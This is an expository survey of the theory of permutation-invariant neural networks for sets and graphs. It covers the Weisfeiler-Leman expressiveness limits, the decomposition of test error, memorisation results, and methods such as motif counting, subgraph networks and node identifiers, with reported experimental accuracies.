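# Expressive power, generalisation and optimisation in neural networks for graphs and sets

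## Expressive power, generalisation and optimisation in networks for sets and graphs

Set networks and graph networks are neural networks whose predictions do not depend on the order in which their input elements are listed. A set network takes a collection of elements, such as the points in a laser scan of a room or the galaxies in a cluster. A graph network takes a collection of nodes and the edges between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the people and friendships in a social network. Renumbering a molecule's atoms does not change its solubility, so a network should predict the same solubility however the atoms are numbered. This property is called permutation invariance. Some networks instead return one output per element, such as a charge for each atom. The corresponding property for these networks is permutation equivariance, which means that reordering the inputs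 reorders the outputs in the same way.

Theorists ask three separate questions about neural networks for sets and graphs. Expressive power is the range of functions that an architecture can represent under some setting of its weights. For graph networks, it usually depends on which pairs of graphs the network can tell apart. Generalisation concerns how far the error on new data exceeds the error on the training examples. Optimisation concerns whether gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the training error, reaches good weights. A proof of expressive power shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not guarantee that a finite data set is enough to identify them or that gradient descent will reach them.

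Most of the early theory of graph networks concerned expressive power. The position paper *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* (2024) described generalisation and optimisation as "severely understudied", and *On the Interplay between Graph Structure and Learning Algorithms* (2025) still pointed to a gap concerning the learning algorithm.

### Three parts of the test error

Write $R(f)$ for the average loss of a function $f$ on new data, which is its test error, and $R_n(f)$ for its average loss on $n$ training examples. Four functions matter:

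- $f^*$, the best predictor of any kind;
- $f_{\mathcal F}$, the best predictor in the class $\mathcal F$ of functions that the architecture can represent;
- $f_n$, the member of $\mathcal F$ with the lowest training error;
- $\tilde f_n$, the function that training actually returns.

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess test error of the trained function into three differences, each averaged over the random choice of training set:

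$$R(\tilde f_n)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal F})-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f_n)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for every class and every training procedure. Approximation error arises when the architecture cannot represent the best predictor. Estimation error arises from choosing a function using a finite sample. The optimisation bracket is the change in test error caused by imperfect training. It is often easier to work with the cause of this change, the amount $R_n(\tilde f_n)-R_n(f_n)$ by which the training error exceeds the lowest the architecture allows, and from here on "optimisation error" means that amount. The distinction matters because stopping training early leaves the training error above its minimum but can still lower the test error.

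Enlarging the class while keeping all its existing functions cannot raise approximation error, since the old best function is still available. Estimation error usually rises, because a larger class contains more functions that fit the training sample by luck. Computing time also rises. Bottou and Bousquet were right to leave the entry for optimisation error open in their table of typical effects, because a bigger network may be harder or easier to train.

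A larger class usually lowers approximation error and raises estimation error, but it could lower both. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out that this trade-off, which textbooks often present as a law, does not follow from the decomposition, which only expresses the total error as a sum of parts.

Estimation error also differs from the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. If a small network has 20% training error and 22% test error, and a larger one has 0% and 10%, the larger network has five times the gap but less than half the test error. Choosing the network with the smaller gap would therefore give worse predictions.

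The best training method can depend on how much computing time is available. Bottou and Bousquet compared ordinary gradient descent, which goes through all the training examples before every step, with stochastic gradient descent, which takes a step after each example. The stochastic method is much worse at minimising the training error exactly, but it gives a lower test error when time rather than data is scarce, because it can process more examples in the time available. Their analysis assumes functions linear in their weights and a convex loss with a single minimum. Deep networks satisfy neither assumption, and gradient descent may also stall at poor weights when training them.

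### Deep Sets

The easiest way to make a network invariant is to treat every element alike and add up the results. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proposed networks of the form

$$f(X)=\rho\Big(\sum_{x\in X}\phi(x)\Big),$$

where $\phi$ is a network that maps each element to a vector and $\rho$ is a second network that turns the summed vector into the output. Addition does not depend on order, so neither does $f$. For a set of numbers one could take $\phi(x)=(1,x,x^2)$. The sum then holds the count, the total and the total of the squares, from which $\rho$ can compute the mean and the variance.

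Zaheer and colleagues proved that every invariant function of a set has the form above for some $\phi$ and $\rho$ when the possible elements are countable, meaning that one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. For finite sets, if $\phi$ maps element number $i$ to $2^{-i}$, the sum written in binary has a 1 in place $i$ after the point exactly when the set contains element $i$. Different sets therefore have different sums, and $\rho$ can be a lookup table from sums to the function's values.

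That lookup table also shows how little the theorem guarantees in practice. Sets that differ only in high-numbered elements have almost equal sums, which $\rho$ may have to map to unrelated outputs. Such a $\rho$ exists, but there is no particular reason to expect a smooth network trained on a few thousand sets to come close to it. The countability assumption also matters, because for real-valued elements Zaheer and colleagues could prove the result only for sets of a fixed size. In that case, the length of the summed vector, the latent dimension, becomes a serious constraint.

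*On permutation-invariant neural networks* (Kimura, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) discusses Deep Sets alongside PointNet, a network for clouds of points in space that pools by taking the largest value in each coordinate instead of the sum. Zaheer and colleagues worked out which standard layers are equivariant. A standard layer on $M$ numbers multiplies them by an $M\times M$ matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear function to each result. It is equivariant exactly when all the diagonal weights are equal and all the off-diagonal weights are equal. Each output then depends on its own input and the total of all the inputs, and a layer for 100 elements has two free weights instead of 10,000.

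### Message passing

A graph network has to use the edges as well. In the scheme that *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out as a common framework for at least eight earlier models, each node $v$ carries a vector $h_v$, which starts as the features of the node. In every round the node adds up messages from its neighbours $N(v)$ and updates its own vector:

$$m_v^{t+1}=\sum_{w\in N(v)}M_t\big(h_v^t,h_w^t,e_{vw}\big),\qquad h_v^{t+1}=U_t\big(h_v^t,m_v^{t+1}\big).$$

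Here $e_{vw}$ holds the features of the edge between $v$ and $w$, such as a bond type, and the functions $M_t$ and $U_t$ are learned. After $T$ rounds a readout function $R$ (not the risk) turns the node vectors into one prediction for the graph, $\hat y=R(\{h_v^T\})$. The model contains a set network in two places, since it combines each node's neighbours as an unordered collection and the readout does the same with all the nodes. Information travels one edge per round, so after $T$ rounds a node's vector depends only on the part of the graph within $T$ steps of it.

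How much can such a network distinguish? The standard yardstick is a procedure from 1968, the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL. It tries to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic, that is, identical up to the numbering of their nodes. All nodes start with the same colour, or with colours for their features if they have any. In each round the colour of a node changes according to

$$c_v^{t+1}=\mathrm{HASH}\big(c_v^t,\{\!\{c_w^t : w\in N(v)\}\!\}\big).$$

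The double braces denote a multiset, a collection in which repeats count, and HASH assigns a new colour to every distinct combination. If the two graphs have different numbers of nodes of some colour at any round, they are not isomorphic. If further rounds no longer separate nodes that share a colour and the counts still agree, the test is inconclusive.

One round distinguishes a path of four nodes from a star of four nodes, because the path has two nodes with one neighbour and two nodes with two neighbours, while the star has three nodes with one neighbour and one node with three.

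A graph made of two separate triangles has six nodes and six edges, and every node has degree two. The same is true of a ring of six nodes.

| Round | Every node of the two triangles | Every node of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | white | white |
| 1 | white with neighbours {white, white}, becomes grey | white with neighbours {white, white}, becomes grey |
| 2 | grey with neighbours {grey, grey}, becomes black | grey with neighbours {grey, grey}, becomes black |

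In every later round, all twelve nodes again share one colour, six in each graph, although one graph is in two pieces and the other is connected.

A message-passing network fails here for the same reason. If all twelve nodes start with the same vector, each receives two identical messages, so they all compute the same new vector, and the readout gets six copies of it from either graph. This happens with any weights and any number of rounds. Suppose the task is to predict whether a graph contains a triangle, and half the data are copies of the two triangles and half are copies of the ring. Every such network misclassifies half the data. This is all approximation error, which no amount of data or training removes. Extra features can remove it. If each node is also given the number of triangles it belongs to, the colours differ before the first round.

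### The 1-WL ceiling

A message-passing network can separate two graphs only if 1-WL separates them, and the example is an instance of this general limit. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, and Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, proved it independently, and both papers were published at conferences in 2019. The proof is by induction on rounds. If two nodes have the same colour after a round, then before that round they had the same colour and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. By the induction hypothesis, the network therefore receives equal vectors at both nodes and, applying the same functions to them, produces equal outputs.

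Networks can also reach this upper bound. Morris and colleagues proved that for any given labelled graph, some setting of the weights reproduces the 1-WL colouring, even in a plain architecture that sums the neighbour vectors. Xu and colleagues proved that a network with enough rounds matches 1-WL if its aggregation, update and readout functions are all injective, meaning that they never map different inputs to the same output. Their proof covers node features from a countable set.

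Injectivity is where common designs fall short. Suppose one node has two neighbours with feature $a$ and another node has three. The mean of the neighbours is $a$ in both cases, and so is the maximum, but the sums are $2a$ and $3a$. In general the mean preserves only the proportions of the different features and the maximum only the list of features present. Xu and colleagues therefore built the Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN, on sums:

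$$h_v^{t+1}=\mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^t+\sum_{w\in N(v)}h_w^t\Big),$$

where MLP stands for a small ordinary network of at least two layers. One layer is not always enough, because without a constant term it can act so much like a linear map that different neighbourhoods collapse to the same sum.

1-WL identifies almost every large random graph, and node features often break the symmetry that makes it fail. However, *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (Morris, Lipman and colleagues, 2023) notes that the test misses triangle counts and cycles more generally, which matter in social networks and chemistry. Tests that colour tuples of $k$ nodes, known as k-WL, grow stronger as $k$ increases. Networks modelled on them can distinguish graphs that 1-WL cannot, but they require more computation.

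Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows the effect of limited expressive power. Two of their nine data sets consist of discussion threads from Reddit, and they gave all nodes in these graphs the same feature. Networks that average over neighbours can then get no information from the graph. They scored 50.0% on the two-class task and 20.0% on the five-class task, the same as guessing, while GIN scored 92.4% and 57.5%. GIN's advantage nearly disappeared on data with informative features. It reached 76.2% on a set of protein graphs, compared with 76.0% for a simple averaging network. On a small set of chemical compounds, an averaging network had the highest score, 66.6% against GIN's 64.6%, though with a spread of about seven points between test folds. Once an architecture can make the distinctions a task requires, the ability to make more may add very little.

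### Capacity and the need for data

To determine in general how much more data the extra expressive power requires, learning theorists need a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. Three such measures recur in work on sets and graphs.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle, but for any four points there is some labelling that no line produces. The number of parameters does not determine the VC dimension. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recall the family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. 1-WL limits the VC dimension of message-passing networks without extra features. No such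 network can give the two triangles one label and the ring another, so a collection that contains both cannot be labelled in every possible way and does not count towards the VC dimension.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels on one particular sample $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Draw signs $\sigma_i=\pm1$ by fair coin flips, find the function that agrees with them best, and average over the flips:

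$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

For functions with values between −1 and 1, a class with a single member scores 0, and a class that can match every pattern of signs scores 1.

The margin is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. If the nearest examples on either side of the boundary lie at −2 and 4 on a number line, a boundary at 0 has margin 2 and a boundary at 1 has margin 3. Unlike the VC dimension, the margin depends on the labels and the learned function, so two networks with the same architecture can have very different margins.

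A larger class is classically expected to need more data. Suppose that on a sample the training error of every function in the class is within $\delta$ of its test error. The function with the lowest training error can then look better than it is by at most $\delta$, and the best function in the class can look worse than it is by at most $\delta$, so the estimation error is at most $2\delta$. For functions linear in $d$ parameters, Bottou and Bousquet quote the standard result that the average value of $\delta$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. Doubling the number of parameters therefore requires twice as many examples to keep the bound the same, and halving the bound with the same number of parameters requires four times as many. If some function in the class fits the data perfectly, the bound improves to roughly $d/n$, up to a logarithmic factor. For classification in general, a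 guarantee of this kind holds for every data distribution if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

An experiment in *Deep Sets* fits the expectation. Zaheer and colleagues trained their network to estimate statistics such as the entropy of a distribution from sets of 300 to 500 samples, and compared it with a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between the training sets. The kernel method had lower error with few training sets, and Deep Sets needed more data to match it. On the high-dimensional problems, Deep Sets eventually had much lower error, partly because the kernel method required too much computation beyond 16,384 training sets. The two methods differ in more than flexibility, so the experiment illustrates the expectation but does not really test it.

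### Networks that can memorise noise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran a more direct test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same networks again with the same settings. With random labels, there is no pattern relating images to labels for the networks to learn.

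A version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million weights reached 100% training accuracy on random labels and 9.78% test accuracy, which is chance level. The same network, trained on the true labels without any of the usual measures against overfitting, reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random training labels. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error rose steadily as that fraction increased.

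A construction in the same paper shows that memorising does not require a special architecture. A two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any labelling of any $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates. The construction uses $d$ weights to project the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, $n$ to place a bend in the function just before each projected point, and $n$ to set the slopes so that the function passes through the required values in turn.

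The generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points on the true labels and about 90 on the random ones, although the architecture, images and training method were the same. This difference is a problem for the classical account because a bound that depends only on the VC dimension has the same value in both cases. To be valid for the random labels, the bound must allow a gap of about 90 points, which makes it too loose to be useful for the true ones. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity have the same problem, since the networks can fit random signs and the complexity is therefore close to its maximum of 1.

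The argument also fails if it assumes that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the class with low capacity. Gradient descent found the weights that fit the noise, so the functions it can reach include the memorising ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that if the data are so noisy that even the best possible predictor is wrong on a fraction $q$ of new examples, a function with zero training error has a gap of at least $q$, however large the sample. No valid bound on the gap can be smaller than $q$, even when the function predicts almost as well as possible.

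These results are consistent with the theorems. A guarantee over all distributions requires low capacity, but a high-capacity class can still do well on the distributions that occur in practice. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly notes that, for some architectures used in practice, the classical trade-off suggests that learning should fail but does not prove it. Margin-based bounds are also consistent with the experiment, at least for now, because the margin can differ between the run on true labels and the run on random ones. The experiment does show that a network does not necessarily predict badly just because its class can fit anything.

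A less famous comparison in the same results is more relevant to sets and graphs. A fully connected network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights also fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly. On the true labels it reached 52.39% test accuracy, more than 33 points below Inception, which had roughly the same number of weights but was designed around the structure of images. Capacity in the classical sense does not account for this difference in accuracy, since both networks could memorise the training set.

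The image results do not carry over to graphs unchanged either, because a message-passing network cannot memorise conflicting labels on graphs that 1-WL fails to separate. Xu and colleagues found that none of their networks could fit the training labels perfectly on one data set of film collaborations. They also found no benefit from a small increase in expressive power. GIN with a trainable $\epsilon$ can separate a few contrived graphs that GIN with $\epsilon=0$ cannot, but the two fitted the training data equally well. The less expressive version scored the same or slightly higher on all nine test sets, for instance 75.1% against 74.3% on the film data. Xu and colleagues suggest that its simplicity may explain this, but chance would also explain it, given the spread of about five points between folds on the film data.

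## Ways to make a graph network more expressive and what they cost

1-WL cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a six-node ring because it records what a node's neighbours look like but not whether they are neighbours of each other. There are four main ways to supply that information: counting small patterns in advance, colouring groups of nodes, running the network on modified copies of the graph, and giving every node an identifier. Plain message passing is the baseline for comparing their time and memory use. On a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, one layer sends a message each way along every edge and stores one vector per node, so the time is roughly linear in $m$.

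### Counting motifs in advance

Bouritsas, Frasca and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Graph Neural Network Expressivity via Subgraph Isomorphism Counting*, add motif counts to ordinary message passing. A motif is a small pattern such as a triangle or a ring of five nodes. Before training, a program counts how many copies of the motif contain each node, and these counts become extra node features. For example, every node has a triangle count of 1 in a graph of two separate triangles and 0 in a six-node ring.

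When the nodes of a motif have different roles, the program keeps a separate count for each role. For example, if the motif is a path of three nodes, each node in a six-node ring is the middle of one path and an end of two others.

Counting stars, motifs in which a centre has several neighbours attached, adds no expressive power because message passing can already work out the number of stars at a node from its degree. Bouritsas and colleagues proved that counting any other connected motif makes the network strictly more expressive than 1-WL. Their chemical example is decalin and bicyclopentyl, two molecules with ten carbon atoms each. 1-WL cannot separate them, but ring counts can, because decalin has two fused rings of six atoms and bicyclopentyl has two rings of five joined by a bond.

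Which graphs these networks can separate depends on the motif they count. Counts of four-cliques (sets of four nodes that are all adjacent) separate two well-known 16-node graphs that even 2-WL, the test on pairs of nodes, cannot. But triangle counts cannot separate two rings of four nodes from one ring of eight, though 2-WL can. Bouritsas and colleagues obtain a network that separates all graphs of $n$ nodes only by counting every pattern of $n-1$ nodes and assuming an old conjecture about reconstructing graphs from their parts.

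Checking every set of $k$ nodes in an $n$-node graph for a motif of size $k$ takes time of order $n^k$. This search runs only once, before training, and Bouritsas and colleagues measured running times far below this worst case on real graphs. After that, the network takes about as much computation as plain message passing. The main difficulty is choosing the motif, which requires some idea of what matters for the task.

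### Colouring pairs and larger tuples

The 2-WL test colours ordered pairs of nodes. A pair $(u,v)$ starts with one of three colours, depending on whether $u$ and $v$ are the same node, neighbours, or neither. In each round the test goes through every node $w$ and records the colours of the two pairs that link $u$ to $v$ through $w$:

$$c^{t+1}_{uv}=\mathrm{HASH}\big(c^t_{uv},\{\!\{(c^t_{uw},c^t_{wv}) : w\in V\}\!\}\big).$$

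Let $u$ and $v$ be neighbours. In the two-triangle graph, the third node of their triangle is adjacent to both and contributes the entry (neighbour, neighbour). In the ring, no node is adjacent to both, so that entry is missing and the colours differ after one round.

The $k$-WL test does the same with tuples of $k$ nodes, replacing each entry of the tuple by $w$ in turn. Papers number these tests in two ways. Many call the version above "folklore" 2-WL. A weaker variant does not record which replacements used the same $w$ and needs triples to match what the folklore version does with pairs, so some papers call this level of expressive power 3-WL. The numbering here follows the folklore version.

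A network that imitates $k$-WL stores $n^k$ vectors and updates each one using $n$ choices of $w$, so a round takes time of order $n^{k+1}$. *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* (Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example for the other kind of network, which works on sets of three nodes. On a 50-node graph, it needs 1,254,400 numbers, whereas message passing needs 3,200. These figures correspond to a vector of length 64 for each of the 19,600 sets and each of the 50 nodes, respectively.

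A more efficient design reaches 2-WL power with $n^2$ vectors by multiplying matrices. For each node $w$, the entry $(AB)_{uv}=\sum_w A_{uw}B_{wv}$ combines the pairs $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$, as the 2-WL update does. Although networks on tuples are computationally demanding, they do not require choosing a motif. According to *Demystifying Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (2024), one family of networks on $k$-tuples can count every pattern of up to $k$ nodes.

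### Running the network on many subgraphs

A subgraph network runs ordinary message passing on a set of graphs derived from the original and pools the results. A common version uses one copy of the graph for each node, with that node marked.

If we mark one node of the two triangles and one node of the ring, the colour counts still agree after one round, because both graphs have one marked node, two nodes next to it and three other nodes. The second round separates the graphs because the marked node's two neighbours are adjacent to each other in the triangle, while in the ring each has a neighbour that is not next to the marked node.

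This version is at least as expressive as 1-WL and at most as expressive as 2-WL. The upper bound holds because the colour of the pair $(v,u)$ can represent the colour of node $u$ in the copy where $v$ is marked, which gives the 2-WL update all the information that message passing uses in that copy. Marking more nodes makes the network more expressive. *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization* (Soeteman and ten Cate, 2025) extends subgraph networks to a hierarchy of increasingly expressive models that in the limit separates all non-isomorphic graphs.

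One layer takes time of order $nm$ on $n$ copies of a graph with $m$ edges, and each further marked node multiplies this by $n$. Restricting each copy to the surroundings of its marked node reduces the time, sometimes greatly, because the surroundings may contain only a few dozen edges.

### Identifiers and universality

Identifiers are computationally the cheapest route to high expressive power, as a graph with 1,000 nodes and 5,000 edges illustrates:

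| Method | Combinations per layer | Vectors stored |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Motif counts | 10,000, after counting once | 1,000 |
| One marked copy per node | 10 million | 1 million |
| 2-WL on pairs | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Identifiers | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Numbering the nodes of each six-node graph from 1 to 6 lets a network distinguish the graph containing the triangle 1, 2, 3 from the ring. In the first round, each node receives its neighbours' numbers, and in the second it receives their lists of neighbours. For each node in the triangle, the two neighbours appear on each other's lists, which doesn't happen for any node on the ring.

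Random numbers can serve as identifiers, since independent draws from a continuous distribution almost never coincide. Abboud and colleagues proved that message passing with random initial features is universal on graphs of bounded size. For any invariant function $f$ on graphs with at most $n$ nodes, and any $\epsilon,\delta>0$, some network has an output $X(G)$ with

$$\Pr\big(|f(G)-X(G)|\le\epsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta\quad\text{for every such graph } G.$$

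Their networks also have a readout over all nodes in every layer, because messages alone cannot travel between disconnected parts of a graph. In the proof, random features give all nodes different labels with high probability. A sentence in a simple logic then describes each labelled graph completely, and message passing can evaluate any sentence in that logic. A yes-or-no function on graphs can be written as a list of such sentences joined by "or", and an extra step extends the result to real-valued functions. The list may be enormous, so the theorem does not guarantee that a network of practical size is enough.

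In *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026) prove that a specified architecture built from small feedforward networks is universal on directed graphs of fixed size with node and edge features. For functions with at least two continuous derivatives, they also bound the number of layers and nonzero weights needed for a given accuracy.

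Keeping the nodes distinct is not enough to make a network universal. In *Finite-Time Node Separation in Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Persistent Gaussian Perturbations*, Haghir Chehreghani (2026) adds fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ after every round. The expected squared distance between any two nodes' vectors of length $d$ is then at least $2\sigma^2d$. This bound is the same for every graph, so it guarantees that the vectors differ but not that they carry useful information about the graph.

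### The output should not depend on the identifiers

Adding arbitrary identifiers removes the permutation invariance that plain message passing has by construction. With random features, the output varies with the draw, and only its distribution is independent of the node order. The network therefore has to learn this invariance from data.

*How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that classify nodes and must give the same answer for every choice of distinct real-valued identifiers. If the functions inside such a network are continuous, and its output must be positive for "yes" and negative for "no", the identifiers add no expressive power.

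To see why, suppose the triangle's nodes have the identifiers $a,b,c$ and the ring's nodes have $a,b,c,a,b,c$ in order. In both graphs, a node labelled $a$ has neighbours labelled $b$ and $c$, and likewise for the others, so message passing computes the same values in both. The ring's identifiers repeat, which isn't allowed, but shifting them very slightly makes all six different and hardly changes the output of a continuous network. So if the network answers "yes" on the triangle, it also answers "yes" on the ring for some permitted identifiers.

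This does not contradict the universality theorem, which allows a failure probability $\delta$. The failures occur when some identifiers are very close together, which is rare when they are drawn at random. Whole-number identifiers also avoid the problem, because the continuous function $\max(0,1-|x-y|)$ is 1 when two whole numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. Soeteman and colleagues also show that with sum aggregation and arbitrary discontinuous functions, networks can express every property of a node that depends only on the graph within a fixed distance. The obstacle is therefore continuity, and in practice its effect depends on how sharply a trained network can distinguish nearby identifiers.

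The predictions of trained networks still depend considerably on the identifiers. In *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) trained several architectures with 64 random features per node, drawing new features for every pass through the training data. They measured how often an example received its most common prediction as the features varied. A network that ignores the identifiers, or uses them correctly, scores 1. In most cases the score fell during training. For one attention-based network it ended at 0.79 on the training molecules of an HIV data set, and at 0.50, the lowest possible value for two classes, on a data set about the blood-brain barrier.

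Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the identifiers, but some of the failure is optimisation error. If the model's most common answer for a molecule comes up in half the draws of identifiers, at most half the answers can be correct, even for training molecules. The training error measured on fresh identifiers is therefore high, although the same architecture could reduce it by ignoring the identifiers.

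Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that a network whose layers are all independent of the identifiers can represent only what it could without them, because the first layer discards their information. Requiring independence only in the last layer allows greater expressive power. Three layers are then enough to detect triangles: the first two pass identifiers along, and the third checks only whether two of them match. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use this result in their training method, ICON, which processes each graph with two random sets of identifiers and penalises differences between the final-layer outputs. This brought the predictions much closer to independence and often improved test performance.

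Gonon and colleagues suggest averaging the predictions over several draws and prove that the averaged networks are still universal. Averaging reduces the variation between outputs but multiplies the computation needed for each prediction by the number of draws.

### How many examples identifiers require

Six nodes can be numbered in 720 ways. For the two triangles, only 10 of these give different labelled graphs, because two numberings differ only if they put different numbers together in a triangle. For the ring, 60 do. A network that uses arbitrary numbering therefore has to learn one answer for 10 labelled graphs and another for 60, instead of one answer for each of two unlabelled graphs.

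In *On the Expressivity and Sample Complexity of Node-Individualized Graph Neural Networks*, Pellizzoni, Schulz and colleagues (2024) use this count to bound the amount of data required. For a network with the full power of 1-WL, the VC dimension equals the number of relabelled graphs that 1-WL can distinguish, which here is 70. For unlabelled graphs with $n$ nodes, arbitrary numbering multiplies the number of graphs by a factor of order $n!$, and random features with $C$ possible values multiply it by a factor of order $C^n$.

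The remedy is to number the nodes by a rule that depends on the graph itself. Pellizzoni and colleagues use Tinhofer's algorithm, which runs 1-WL and, if several nodes share a colour, gives one of them a new colour and runs 1-WL again, until all the colours differ. The order of the colours gives the numbering. In the two triangles and the ring, a symmetry of the graph can exchange any nodes that are tied, so it doesn't matter which one gets the new colour. Each graph therefore receives a single numbering, which reduces the 70 labelled graphs to two. The Tinhofer numbering also leaves the VC dimension unchanged on all graphs that 1-WL identifies.

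In an experiment on telling regular graphs apart, networks with random features or arbitrary numbering needed several renumbered copies of each graph to generalise, and the generalisation gap was larger for larger graphs. The theory predicts the direction of this effect, but the effect was far smaller than a factor of $n!$, which is about $3.6\times10^{14}$ for 17 nodes, so the bound is very pessimistic. With the Tinhofer numbering, one copy of each graph was enough on one of the two graph families.

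A consistent numbering did not solve a second task, detecting a given pattern in graphs where every node has three neighbours. Pellizzoni and colleagues compared ordinary networks with a subgraph network that processes each node's surroundings separately and outputs "yes" if any of them contains the pattern. The table gives training and test accuracy in per cent. The last pattern is two nodes that share the same three neighbours.

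| Network | Identifiers | Triangle | Five-node ring | Two nodes with three shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | none | 50.1 / 49.0 | 50.1 / 49.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| Whole graph | arbitrary | 100 / 59.8 | 100 / 50.4 | 100 / 59.6 |
| Whole graph | Tinhofer | 100 / 62.0 | 100 / 47.0 | 100 / 62.0 |
| Surroundings | none | 100 / 100 | 92.3 / 89.4 | 74.1 / 74.2 |
| Surroundings | arbitrary | 100 / 100 | 99.4 / 90.6 | 97.0 / 71.6 |
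| Surroundings | Tinhofer | 100 / 100 | 99.8 / 99.6 | 100 / 100 |

The whole-graph network cannot fit the training data without identifiers, which is approximation error. Adding identifiers lets it fit the training data perfectly, but it then predicts little better than chance on new graphs. The Tinhofer numbering hardly changes this, presumably because the nodes of the same pattern still get different numbers in different graphs. There are far fewer distinct small neighbourhoods than whole graphs, and the same ones recur in many graphs, so each appears often enough in training for the network to learn it.

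Pellizzoni and colleagues also designed a weaker numbering for whole graphs. If two molecules differ in a single atom, the ordinary Tinhofer numbering may change the numbers of many other atoms, making the molecules look very different. The weaker version only numbers nodes that 1-WL cannot tell apart and leaves the rest unchanged, so similar molecules remain similar.

On a data set of chemical compounds, where 1-WL already separates nearly all of them, a five-layer network without identifiers reached 83.8% test accuracy. Arbitrary numbering lowered this to 67.8%, the ordinary Tinhofer numbering to 71.5%, and the weaker version only to 81.9%. On collaboration networks without node features, the weaker version raised the test accuracy of a two-layer network from 75.3% to 80.8%, even though the generalisation gap grew from zero to 12.2 points.

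### Training with random features

Abboud and colleagues built a data set, EXP, to test how well networks use expressive power beyond 1-WL. It contains 600 pairs of graphs that encode logical formulas. In each pair, one formula is satisfiable, meaning some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true, and the other is not. 1-WL cannot separate the two graphs, but 2-WL can. Ordinary message passing therefore scores exactly 50%.

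With random initial features, the same kind of network reached between 96.6% and 98.0%, depending on the distribution of the features. A full network on sets of three nodes reached 99.7%. Two other networks designed to go beyond 1-WL stayed at 50.0%. One saves memory by ignoring sets of three nodes that are not connected, but these graphs differ in exactly those sets. The other, the matrix-multiplication network, has 2-WL power in theory, but Abboud and colleagues could not get it to fit even the training data well. If the theory applies at the size they used, approximation error cannot explain this failure, so optimisation is the likelier cause.

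The networks with random features needed careful tuning of the learning rate and other settings, and took more than 100 epochs to reach their best accuracy, compared with about 10 for the three-node network. Abboud and colleagues explain that these networks must first use the random values to detect structure and then learn to be robust to the randomness. But on a 50-node graph, the three-node network handles about 390 times as many numbers per layer, so 10 of its epochs may well take longer than 100 epochs of the others.

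Identifiers do not always slow training. Pellizzoni and colleagues found that a single layer with the Tinhofer numbering learned to tell graphs apart faster and more steadily than ordinary networks with five to nine layers. On two real molecular data sets, the ordinary networks had enough layers in theory but did not come close to 100% accuracy within 1,000 epochs. A consistent numbering removes the need to carry information across many layers and does not introduce new noise in each epoch.

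In a second data set, CEXP, Abboud and colleagues altered half of the pairs so that 1-WL could separate them. A network with only random features scored below 60% on this easier half, whereas networks that randomised part of each node vector did very well on both halves. The fully random network had also lost the node types, which the others kept in the rest of the vector. The result therefore supports adding random features to the original ones, but it does not show that less randomness is better in itself.

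### Random features on large graphs

The universality theorems allow a different network for each graph size. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, ask what one fixed network can compute on graphs of every size. They assume that if no initial feature changes by more than $\delta$, the output changes by at most $L\delta$, with the same constant $L$ for all graphs. Networks that average over neighbours satisfy this, and so do networks that sum over neighbours if the number of neighbours is bounded.

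Under that assumption, rounding every random feature to the nearest of finitely many values changes the average output by at most $L$ times the largest rounding error. A fixed network with continuous random features is therefore hardly more powerful than one that gives each node one of $q$ random colours. In a large enough graph, many nodes share a colour, so the colours no longer identify individual nodes.

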